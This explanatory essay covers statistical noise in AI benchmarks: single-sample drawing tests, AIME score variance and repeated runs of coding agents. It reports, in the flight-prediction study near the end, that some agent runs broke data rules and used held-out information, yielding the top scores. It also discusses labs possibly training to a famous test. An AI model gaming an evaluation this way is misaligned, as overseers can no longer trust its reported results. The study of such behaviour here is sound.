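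More judging does not answer this objection. Suppose the quality of a model's pictures varies from draw to draw with variance d², and a single judgment adds an error with variance j². After m independent judgments of one picture, the variance of the model's score is

d² + j²/m

Each of Willison's pictures was in about 33 matchups, which makes the second term small. The first term stays the same however many matchups he runs, and only new pictures from the same model can reduce it.

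If 30 equally good models each drew one picture, a judge that never made a mistake would still rank them from first to thirtieth, and the top picture would typically be about four standard deviations better than the bottom one. New pictures from the same models would give an unrelated order. Judging the original pictures again would give exactly the same order, which could be mistaken for proof that the ranking of the models is reliable.

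How much this matters depends on the gap between the models. The table shows how often the worse of two models would win, even with a perfect judge. The gap is given in standard deviations of the quality of a single model's pictures, and quality is assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models.

| Gap between the models | 1 picture each | 3 pictures each | 10 pictures each | 30 pictures each |
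|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

One picture per model is therefore decent evidence of a very large gap between models. Willison (2026) calls the pelican from Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, "terrible". In October 2026 he got two pictures from its successor and described the better one as good. Few people would need more pictures to believe that the newer model draws better. The pictures also work as illustrations because anyone can judge them at a glance.

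In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) says that the title of best model changed hands five times in November 2025. He thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of the five contenders he showed, but one picture from each can't establish the order of models this close. In April 2026, a Qwen model small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. Willison took this mainly as a sign that the test was no longer useful. He may be right, but the result could also have come from one lucky picture and one unlucky one. A few more pictures from each model would have helped to show which explanation was correct.

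Willison now usually asks for one picture at each reasoning level, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. When DeepSeek V4 Pro drew in a different style at each of three levels, he said he had not noticed this in any other model. With only one picture per level, we can't tell whether the setting or chance caused the difference. His grid for Google's Gemini 4 models in November 2026 is more convincing. He judged Carbon's pelicans better than Neon's, and Neon's better than Hydrogen's. If that order held at all three levels, the result is unlikely to be chance, since three equally good models would have only a 1 in 36 chance of being ranked in the same order every time. However, he knew which model had drawn each picture, which may have influenced his judgment.

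He also doesn't always choose the featured picture in the same way. For Claude Fable 5.2 he showed the best result from five levels, one of which produced no image, while for GPT-6.2 Astra he showed the result from the highest level. He links to the other pictures, but a reader who compares only the two featured ones is comparing the best of four pictures with a single sample.

### Would a laboratory train for pelicans?

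Willison's second reason for choosing the task weakened as the test became famous. Google included a pelican on a bicycle in its 2025 conference keynote, and he joked that he would have to switch to another test. If a lab trained its model on this prompt, a good pelican would no longer be much evidence of the model's other abilities.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that a laboratory that did so would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, he would test it on other creatures and vehicles, and a sharp drop in quality would reveal the training. He added that even the best models' pelicans still looked "laughably awful", and that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had denied that the company optimises its models for SVG art.

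The argument works only against narrow training. In February 2026 Jeff Dean of Google posted a video showing Gemini 3.1 Pro's animated pelican, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. A model trained on many such scenes would pass Willison's check.

The forum user Topfi thought some models already failed it. The Qwen model that had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 drew a barely recognisable sloth on a skateboard, and Grok 4 Fast did no better with a mushroom in a rowboat. These examples have the same weakness as the pelicans, because each is a single picture. Topfi was also looking for failures, and sloths may be harder to draw.

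### Castillo's grid of 48 prompts

A fair check needs many related prompts, chosen before anyone sees the pictures, and several samples of each. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) describes a check he ran in July 2026 for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), keeping Willison's wording almost unchanged. Seven models from different laboratories drew each of the 48 combinations three times at temperature 1.0, for 1,008 pictures in total. He had to repeat a request only 11 times because a model returned no usable SVG.

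GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated every picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two went together. Castillo averaged the three ratings into one score. If a laboratory had trained a model for the test, he expected that model's pelicans, bicycles or pelicans on bicycles to be unusually good by its standards.

Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. This low rank doesn't rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be so hard to draw that it would rank low even with that training. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures, and bicycles have more parts to get wrong than skateboards do.

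To allow for difficulty, Castillo used a regression, which here means splitting each score into parts that add up:

score = the laboratory's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the laboratory's extra on pelicans + its extra on bicycles + its extra on pelicans riding bicycles + luck

Suppose one laboratory's pictures usually score 0.3 above average, and pictures of pelicans on bicycles usually score 0.4 below average. The laboratory's pelicans on bicycles should then score about 0.1 below average. If they score 0.2 above average instead, they are 0.3 higher than expected. The laboratory's other pictures of pelicans and of bicycles show how much of that difference comes from drawing either one well, and the rest is specific to the combination.

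The extras on pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistically significant. On bicycles, they ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest extra on the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2. Castillo had also noticed GLM-5.2's first pelican when he looked through the pictures.

The regression could not have detected training for the prompt if all seven laboratories had done it equally. Each extra is relative to the average laboratory, so the regression would have treated pelicans on bicycles as an easier combination. The plain rankings are the only evidence against that possibility. Herons, which are fairly similar birds, scored higher than pelicans, which would be unexpected if every laboratory had trained for pelicans.

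### One significant result in 21 tests

Three extras for each of seven laboratories make 21 tests. Only the test for Gemini's bicycles met the usual standard for significance, a p-value below 0.05. Its p-value was 0.022, which means that if the true effect were zero, there would be a 2.2% chance of seeing an effect at least that large.

This result may be a false alarm, even though Google is the one laboratory whose staff Willison knows to have worked on SVG specifically. At a threshold of 0.05, 21 tests should produce about one false alarm (21 × 0.05 = 1.05) even if no laboratory did anything unusual. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66%, and the chance of at least one p-value as low as Gemini's would be 37%.

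The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Gemini's p-value of 0.022 is about nine times that threshold, so it doesn't pass.

The correction makes real effects harder to find, and this experiment already had trouble finding them. Castillo reports that the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points either way on average. That figure probably describes the extra boosts for the exact combination, which are based on three pictures per laboratory, because Gemini's bicycle effect of 0.27 could not have been significant with an interval that wide. With an interval of ±0.6, a real boost of half a point would reach the ordinary significance threshold only about 37% of the time, and the corrected threshold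 about 8% of the time. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would require roughly nine times as many pictures of the combination, or 27 from each laboratory.

The experiment therefore makes a large, narrow boost at one laboratory unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. It also can't detect whether a laboratory trained its model on SVG drawing in general, because that model would improve in all 48 cells and look like any other model that draws well. Castillo thinks general training is the more plausible explanation. It's debatable whether this would be cheating, since drawing any animal on any vehicle is a real skill, but a good pelican from such a model would be weaker evidence of other abilities.

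Castillo also checked whether the pictures looked memorised. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which some people had taken as a sign of a stock image, but so did 81% of all the bicycle pictures and 78% of all the pelicans. Antelopes and pelicans on scooters each faced right in 20 of 21 pictures. Anyone who searches 48 combinations for oddities will find some, for the same reason that running 21 tests produces a false alarm. For example, every flamingo on a boat was drawn with a sun, which nobody takes as evidence that a laboratory trained for that picture.

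### What the judging model could get wrong

GPT-5.6 Luna gave every score in the experiment. Castillo did not check whether it would give the same picture the same score twice, and he did little to align its scores with human judgment. Luna is also from the same family as one of the models it scored, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The family connection is probably the smallest of these problems. If the judge favours OpenAI's style, it raises OpenAI's scores in all 48 cells, and the regression counts that as part of the laboratory's general level. Random errors in judging do more harm, because they widen the intervals. A judge that couldn't tell a good pelican from a passable one would be worse still, because it would give both the same rating and a real boost could go undetected. Scoring a few hundred pictures twice and having people rate a sample of them would have shown how serious these problems were.

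In the grid, some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. A second model, which listed what it recognised in each picture, found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane pictures. None of the other vehicles had that problem, so low scores for planes partly reflect the wording. Castillo says he should have written "airplane". If the test had used only one prompt, a misunderstanding like this could have decided the result.

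### Twelve thousand lists of uses for a plastic bottle

Three samples per prompt give only a rough idea of how much luck contributes to creative work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of ten versions of a prompt, giving 12,000 in total. The prompt asked for a list of uses for a plastic bottle, a standard exercise in creativity research. One version was full of typing errors, and another told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The researchers counted the ideas and used software to rate their originality from 1 to 5.

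They then divided the total variance among its sources:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| How a particular model responds to a particular prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A share of 10.6% is enough to affect comparisons. If the scores follow bell curves, one answer each from two randomly chosen models would put them in the wrong order for that prompt about 13% of the time on originality and about 20% of the time on number of ideas. Those are averages over all pairs of models, and models with similar scores would be misordered more often. Each originality score is also an average over a list of ideas, which ranged from about 14 for Gemini 3 Pro to more than 150 for some OpenAI models. A single drawing involves no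 such averaging, so luck could well account for more of the variance there, although a study of one task can't establish that.

Haase and colleagues warn that relying on a single sample is riskier for some models than for others. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second in originality on every prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt described it as the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th on others. The variance of its rank was 8.32, against 0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers infer that a single sample could easily misplace Grok. This inference goes a little beyond the data, because they calculated the ranks from averages of about 100 answers per prompt. The variance therefore shows how much Grok's rank depended on the prompt, not how much its answers to the same prompt differed.

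Luck did matter for Grok's best work. It ranked third on average but produced 66 of the answers in the most original 1%, 5.5 times its expected share, and only some of its runs reached that level. Haase and colleagues found that average originality stabilizes after fairly few samples, but they recommend at least 50 for estimating how often a model does something exceptional. Drawing fifty pelicans with each model would remove most of the luck from Willison's test, but the rank of a model like Grok 4.1 might still change with a different prompt, such as an otter on a scooter.

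## Mathematics contest scores from 30 questions

A mathematics contest avoids most of the problems with the pelican test. Each question has one right answer, so nobody has to judge a drawing, and a model answers 30 questions instead of drawing one picture. Even so, gains that several research teams announced on such a contest shrank or vanished when others repeated the test.

The contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Students have three hours to solve 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*. They sit one of two papers, so each year produces 30 questions. Only strong students qualify, and their median score is four to six out of 15, according to *AIME*, a leaderboard page from the model-testing company Vals AI. The answers are easy to check and hard to guess, which made the AIME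 a convenient test for reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer). *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives the 2025 questions a usage count of 61, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions.

If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from 32% to 68%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 9.1, or 12.9 points, so on this calculation two models must be about 25 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so that gap is about eight questions.

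The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but at 95% confidence the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could be as low as 90%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars based on that theorem are usually much too narrow on small tests.

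### Twenty runs of the same exam

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave the 2024 AIME 20 times to each of nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the software picks. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points. On a different contest, which has 40 questions, they varied by up to 13.

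At one point the researchers call these figures standard deviations, but they are more likely ranges. Independent attempts at 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and in the paper's results most of these models have standard deviations between 3 and 8. With a standard deviation of 4 or 5, a range of 15 points or more across 20 runs is normal.

Larger models' scores also vary between runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times each on the 2025 AIME to see how Microsoft's new 14-billion-parameter model compared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranged from 30% to 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. With one run each, the two could have tied at 70%, although their averages were about 31 points apart. Even two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points.

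The ranges come from smoothed curves, which probably widen them. The DeepSeek model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, and 50 runs with that standard deviation would usually span about 26 points, not 40.

### Which training gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other teams had built from a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers. They ran each model ten times on both years' questions, using the same software and hardware. The table shows each model's gain, in points, over the original. The standard errors, calculated here from the published spreads, reflect only random variation between runs.

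| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (standard error 2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several contests, but in the retest, Open-RS3's gains were indistinguishable from zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

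They also interpreted the smaller gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL on the newer questions as overfitting, meaning that training had suited the models to existing tests without making them much better at mathematics. The evidence that these two models overfit is thin. FastCuRL's gain shrank by 2.9 points between the two years, with a standard error of 2.9. LIMR, trained from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, is a much clearer case. It gained 10.0 points on the 2024 questions and lost 0.9 on the 2025 ones.

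Supervised fine-tuning, here meaning training on worked solutions from a stronger model, held up better. OpenThinker scored 18 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 questions and 19 points higher on the 2025 questions. Gains that large would have been fairly safe to report even from a handful of runs.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the attempts

Running a model ten or fifty times makes its score steadier, but every run uses the same 30 questions. In the formula from Zhang and colleagues, more runs reduce the variance from luck in the attempts but not the variance from the choice of questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic had earlier separated the same two sources of variance in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool.

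The question variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from one question to another. The attempt variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the success rate on each. For a single run, the two add up to s(1 − s), which gives the standard error at the start of this section.

In the Phi-4 results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 51.5% on the 2025 AIME, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs. That variation reflects only luck in the attempts, because the questions never changed. The total standard error for one run is 9.1 points, so the choice of questions contributes √(9.1² − 5.8²), or 7.0 points.

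| Questions | Runs | Standard error from attempts | Standard error from questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Running the same 30 questions a hundred times takes as many attempts as running 3,000 different questions once. The 95% interval for the model's success rate on questions of this kind is about 14 points either way in the first case and less than 2 in the second.

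The same DeepSeek model averaged 69.3% on the 2024 AIME, 18 points higher than on the 2025 AIME. The choice of questions gives each year's score a standard error of 7.0 points, so it alone would often produce a gap of 10 points and occasionally one of 18. Another possible explanation is that the model saw some of the 2024 questions during training.

The question variance matters when a claim covers more than the questions on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public, so a learner only needs to know those questions. Similarly, the question variance doesn't matter for the claim that a model solves about half of the 2025 AIME, but it does for the claim that the model is good at contest mathematics.

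Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either, even if it makes every run identical. Miller works through a true-or-false test on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With ordinary sampling, the question variance is 1/12 and the attempt variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0% or 100%. The attempt variance falls to 0, but the question variance rises to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is therefore unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

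### Comparing two models question by question

Most people read benchmark scores to find out which model is better, and the choice of questions matters less for that comparison. If both models take the same exam, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the models' results on each question, not only their totals.

Suppose that model A solves 19 of 30 questions (63%) and model B solves 12 (40%). Their separate 95% intervals, 46% to 81% and 22% to 58%, overlap. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the separate scores, is 12.5 points, so the gap of 23 points falls just short of significance. But the same totals can arise in different ways:

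| | Models find the same questions hard | Models agree only by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11 | 7 |
| Only A right | 8 | 12 |
| Only B right | 1 | 5 |
| Neither right | 10 | 6 |
| Standard error of the difference | 9.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equal | 3.9% | 14% |

Only questions that exactly one model solves can show which model is better. In the first case there are nine of these, and A solves eight. If the models were equally good, each of the nine would be a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 3.9% of the time. In the second case A solves 12 of 17, and a split at least that uneven would happen 14% of the time. The first result is decent evidence that A is better on questions of this kind, even though the models' separate error bars overlap.

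The general formula is

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and the larger it is, the more pairing helps. Miller calls this a free gain in precision because it requires no extra runs. However, it requires both models' results on every question, which published tables rarely include.

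Readers who have only the total scores can use a shortcut from Wang. He compared every pair of models on many tests, using millions of answers, and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For scores near 50% on 30 questions, that is 9.1 points, so a gap of 18 points, or six questions, would be significant. The first case in the table fits this rule well. But Wang presents results for tests with hundreds of questions, so the rule is only a rough guide to the AIME.

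Pairing reduces the uncertainty from the questions, and averaging several runs reduces the uncertainty from the attempts. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with one run each and separate error bars had to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to about 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

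### Runs that vary more than coin flips

These calculations assume that a model has a fixed success rate, p, on each question and that its attempts are independent. The number of successes in k attempts at a question then has a variance of kp(1 − p). *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) found that real results on the 2025 AIME and on Toolathlon, a test for agents, vary more than this. This extra variation is called overdispersion.

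They started from the simplest form of item response theory, which uses only ability and difficulty, and then let the success rate for each system and question vary randomly around the predicted value. This fitted the results markedly better. With the added variation, the variance of the number of successes is

kp(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question. Even a small ρ matters when there are many runs. If ρ were 0.1, for instance, 12 runs would be worth about as much as 5.7 independent ones, 100 runs would be worth 9.2, and no number of runs would be worth more than 10. Buran and Čadek found that the extra variation hardly changed the ranking of the systems, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The practical risk is therefore greatest for systems with similar scores.

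One possible cause of the extra variation is that runs may share some condition that shifts all their scores together. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points between clusters. A dozen runs on one cluster would agree with each other reasonably well and would not show this difference.

A model may also have particular strengths that a single ability score doesn't capture. If it is unusually good at geometry, all its attempts at geometry questions will tend to beat the prediction. This is part of the question variance, and repeated attempts measure it correctly. However, the number of successes on each question can't distinguish the effect of a model's strengths from the effect of the conditions it ran under. Spreading the runs over different days and machines would help, because the scores would then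 shift if the conditions mattered.

### When a dozen runs are enough

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as the AIME. How many more are worth doing depends on the size of the attempt variance relative to the question variance.

For a single model's score, a dozen runs are usually enough. In the DeepSeek example, 12 runs bring the total standard error down to 7.2 points, and infinitely many would bring it down only to 7.0, so reducing it further requires more questions.

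Comparisons between models can benefit from more runs, because pairing has already removed much of the uncertainty from the questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model. In paired comparisons, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from a single round of attempts. If it is exactly half, 12 runs leave the total standard error 15% above its minimum, which is good enough for most purposes. But for two models trained separately from the same starting version and tested on coding tasks, the standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of that from a single round. Twelve runs would then leave the total at twice its minimum, so further runs would still be worthwhile.

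This minimum can still be too high for the gap that someone wants to detect. Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two models requires about 969 questions, which is about 32 years of AIME questions at 30 a year. The calculation assumes a paired comparison, no random variation between attempts at the same question, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores on individual questions.

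Experiments with shortened tests support the same conclusion. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked whether a small selection of questions ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, no method of selecting ten questions did this 80% of the time for models 3.5 points apart. Ranking fairly similar models reliably often took 250 questions, and with that many, random selection worked about as well as the more sophisticated methods.

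### The AIME in 2026

Reporting has improved, but unevenly. In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues still describe evaluations as often relying on a single sample or on greedy decoding. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. It adds that when AI companies do draw error bars, they almost always show one standard error each way. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is nearly twice as wide.

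Vals AI, one of the more careful testers, combined the 2024 and 2025 questions into a test of 60 and ran every model eight times. By April 2026 this was no longer enough to separate the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 98.1%, and the model in twelfth place had 95.4%, a difference of 13 out of 480 attempts. A model that misses one question in all eight runs loses 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

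Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. The AIME still separates weaker models, and many on the same leaderboard scored below 50%, but it can't show which of the leading models is best at mathematics. More runs wouldn't change that, because those models differ on almost none of the questions.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how their platform, MathArena, replaced its contest questions with problems from recent research papers. Some require a final answer, some require a computer-checked proof, and others present a false claim to test whether the model will offer a proof anyway. The active set of 373 questions separates models clearly, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 80.6% and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 54%. These questions are getting easier for models too. The top score a year earlier was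 a little under 20%, and in August 2026 the researchers changed how they select problems for two of the three tests to make those tests harder.

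## Coding agents run ten times on the same 500 tasks

The answer to an AIME question is one number, which a model produces in a single stretch of text. A coding agent takes dozens of steps, searching files, editing code and running programs, before anyone can grade the result. Each attempt costs far more, and most evaluators have run coding agents only once per task.

The standard test for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each task comes from a bug report or request that was made to an open-source Python project and later resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code. It solves the task only if the new code passes every test in two automated sets, which the agent never sees. The first set fails on the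 old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches changes that break something else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, report that most researchers run an agent once on each task and publish the share it solved as pass@1. Cost is probably the main reason, since an average attempt in the paper's experiments used about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls, such as file searches. Another reason may be that an average over 500 tasks is steadier than one over 30 contest questions, but many of the improvements that researchers announce are only 2 or 3 points.

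### Sixty thousand attempts

To measure the spread, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. The researchers wrote one harness, nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have been trained in it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview had been trained in it. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. That makes 12 setups, and ten runs of each on 500 tasks come to 60,000 attempts.

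The table gives the average score in each setup, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
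| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who got the lower score, changed a line of the prompt and then got the higher score would have seen a 3.6-point gain even if the change had no effect. These ranges are about as wide as the standard deviations predict, since the highest and lowest of ten runs are typically about three standard deviations apart. The range tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare.

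Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. The increase may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't make scores on this test repeatable, and it may also make the agent perform worse, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, which lost 15 points in R2E-Gym.

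### How two runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs of the same task token by token. At the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview's runs in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, where tiny differences in a server's arithmetic can still change the choice between nearly tied tokens, they typically diverged at the 56th. At both temperatures, this usually happened within the first 1% of the run. After that, each run builds on different text, so the agent may run a different command, read a different file and reach a different diagnosis.

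In one task, the agent had to change the web framework Django so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, which divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only the file where it expected the class to be, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

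One pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the 94th token decided the outcome. If both runs had begun with the same search, they would still have had many later chances to diverge. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically split at the 56th token instead of the fifth, but its scores were no steadier, so the exact position of the first difference doesn't seem to matter much.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents take on longer tasks. That may be true of a single task, but the average pass rate can vary only so much between runs. If attempts are independent, its standard deviation on 500 tasks can't exceed √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, however long the tasks are. It reaches that limit only if the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task.

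### Three scores for one agent

At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks (about 172) on an average run. It solved 52.9% (about 265) at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% (about 78) in all five. Devstral-2 in nano-agent, also in the table, was more consistent.

| Agent | All five attempts (pass^5) | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) |
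|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

For 37% of the tasks, five attempts by DeepSWE-preview would include both a success and a failure.

The 52.9% helps only a user who can tell which of the five attempts worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests show this, but a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests. Choosing among attempts works better where the user can score them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and measured how often the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The original program did so 71.5% of the time. Picking the attempt that scored best of three on one set of flights raised the score on a separate, hidden set by a median of 0.8 points over a single attempt.

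They first had to throw out runs that broke the rules on data, mostly by using information that the rules kept out of training. Only 10 of the 312 runs in that part of the study did so, but those 10 included the seven highest scores. Anyone who kept only the best of many runs would probably have kept one that broke the rules.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are equally good, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

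√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

One of the two agents will therefore lead by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. If each agent runs ten times, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 2.1/√10, or about 0.7 points, and a lead of 2 points or more occurs only about 0.3% of the time.

A power calculation turns this around and asks how many runs are needed to detect a real lead. With a standard deviation σ and a real lead Δ, the number of runs of each agent is

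n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead. For a 2-point lead and a standard deviation of 1.5, the answer is 8.8, which rounds up to nine. Bjarnason and colleagues worked it out for the smallest, median and largest spreads they observed:

| Real lead | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
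|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. The smallest entries are too low, because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows the spread, which can't be estimated from a single run. For single runs, it is safer to assume the 2.2-point limit. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points, so luck in the attempts is unlikely to explain a lead of more than about 6 points.

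Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends choosing before the test how large a lead would change a decision, and running each setup at least three times. She learned this from her own tool, on which one setup led another by 0.054, mostly because of a single task. When she ran both three times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

Three runs won't be enough when there is only one task, because the variation between runs can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of a harness and a model 52 times each on the flight program. Scores from identical runs of the median pairing had a standard deviation of 1.07 points, while the best and worst pairings were only 0.95 points apart on average. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the pairings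 apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### What repetition costs and what it leaves out

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one run through SWE-bench Verified used about 213 million tokens. At that rate, running two agents ten times each would use 4.3 billion tokens. Detecting a 1-point lead would take 36 runs of each agent, or 15 billion tokens in total. The money for those runs might be better spent on something else.

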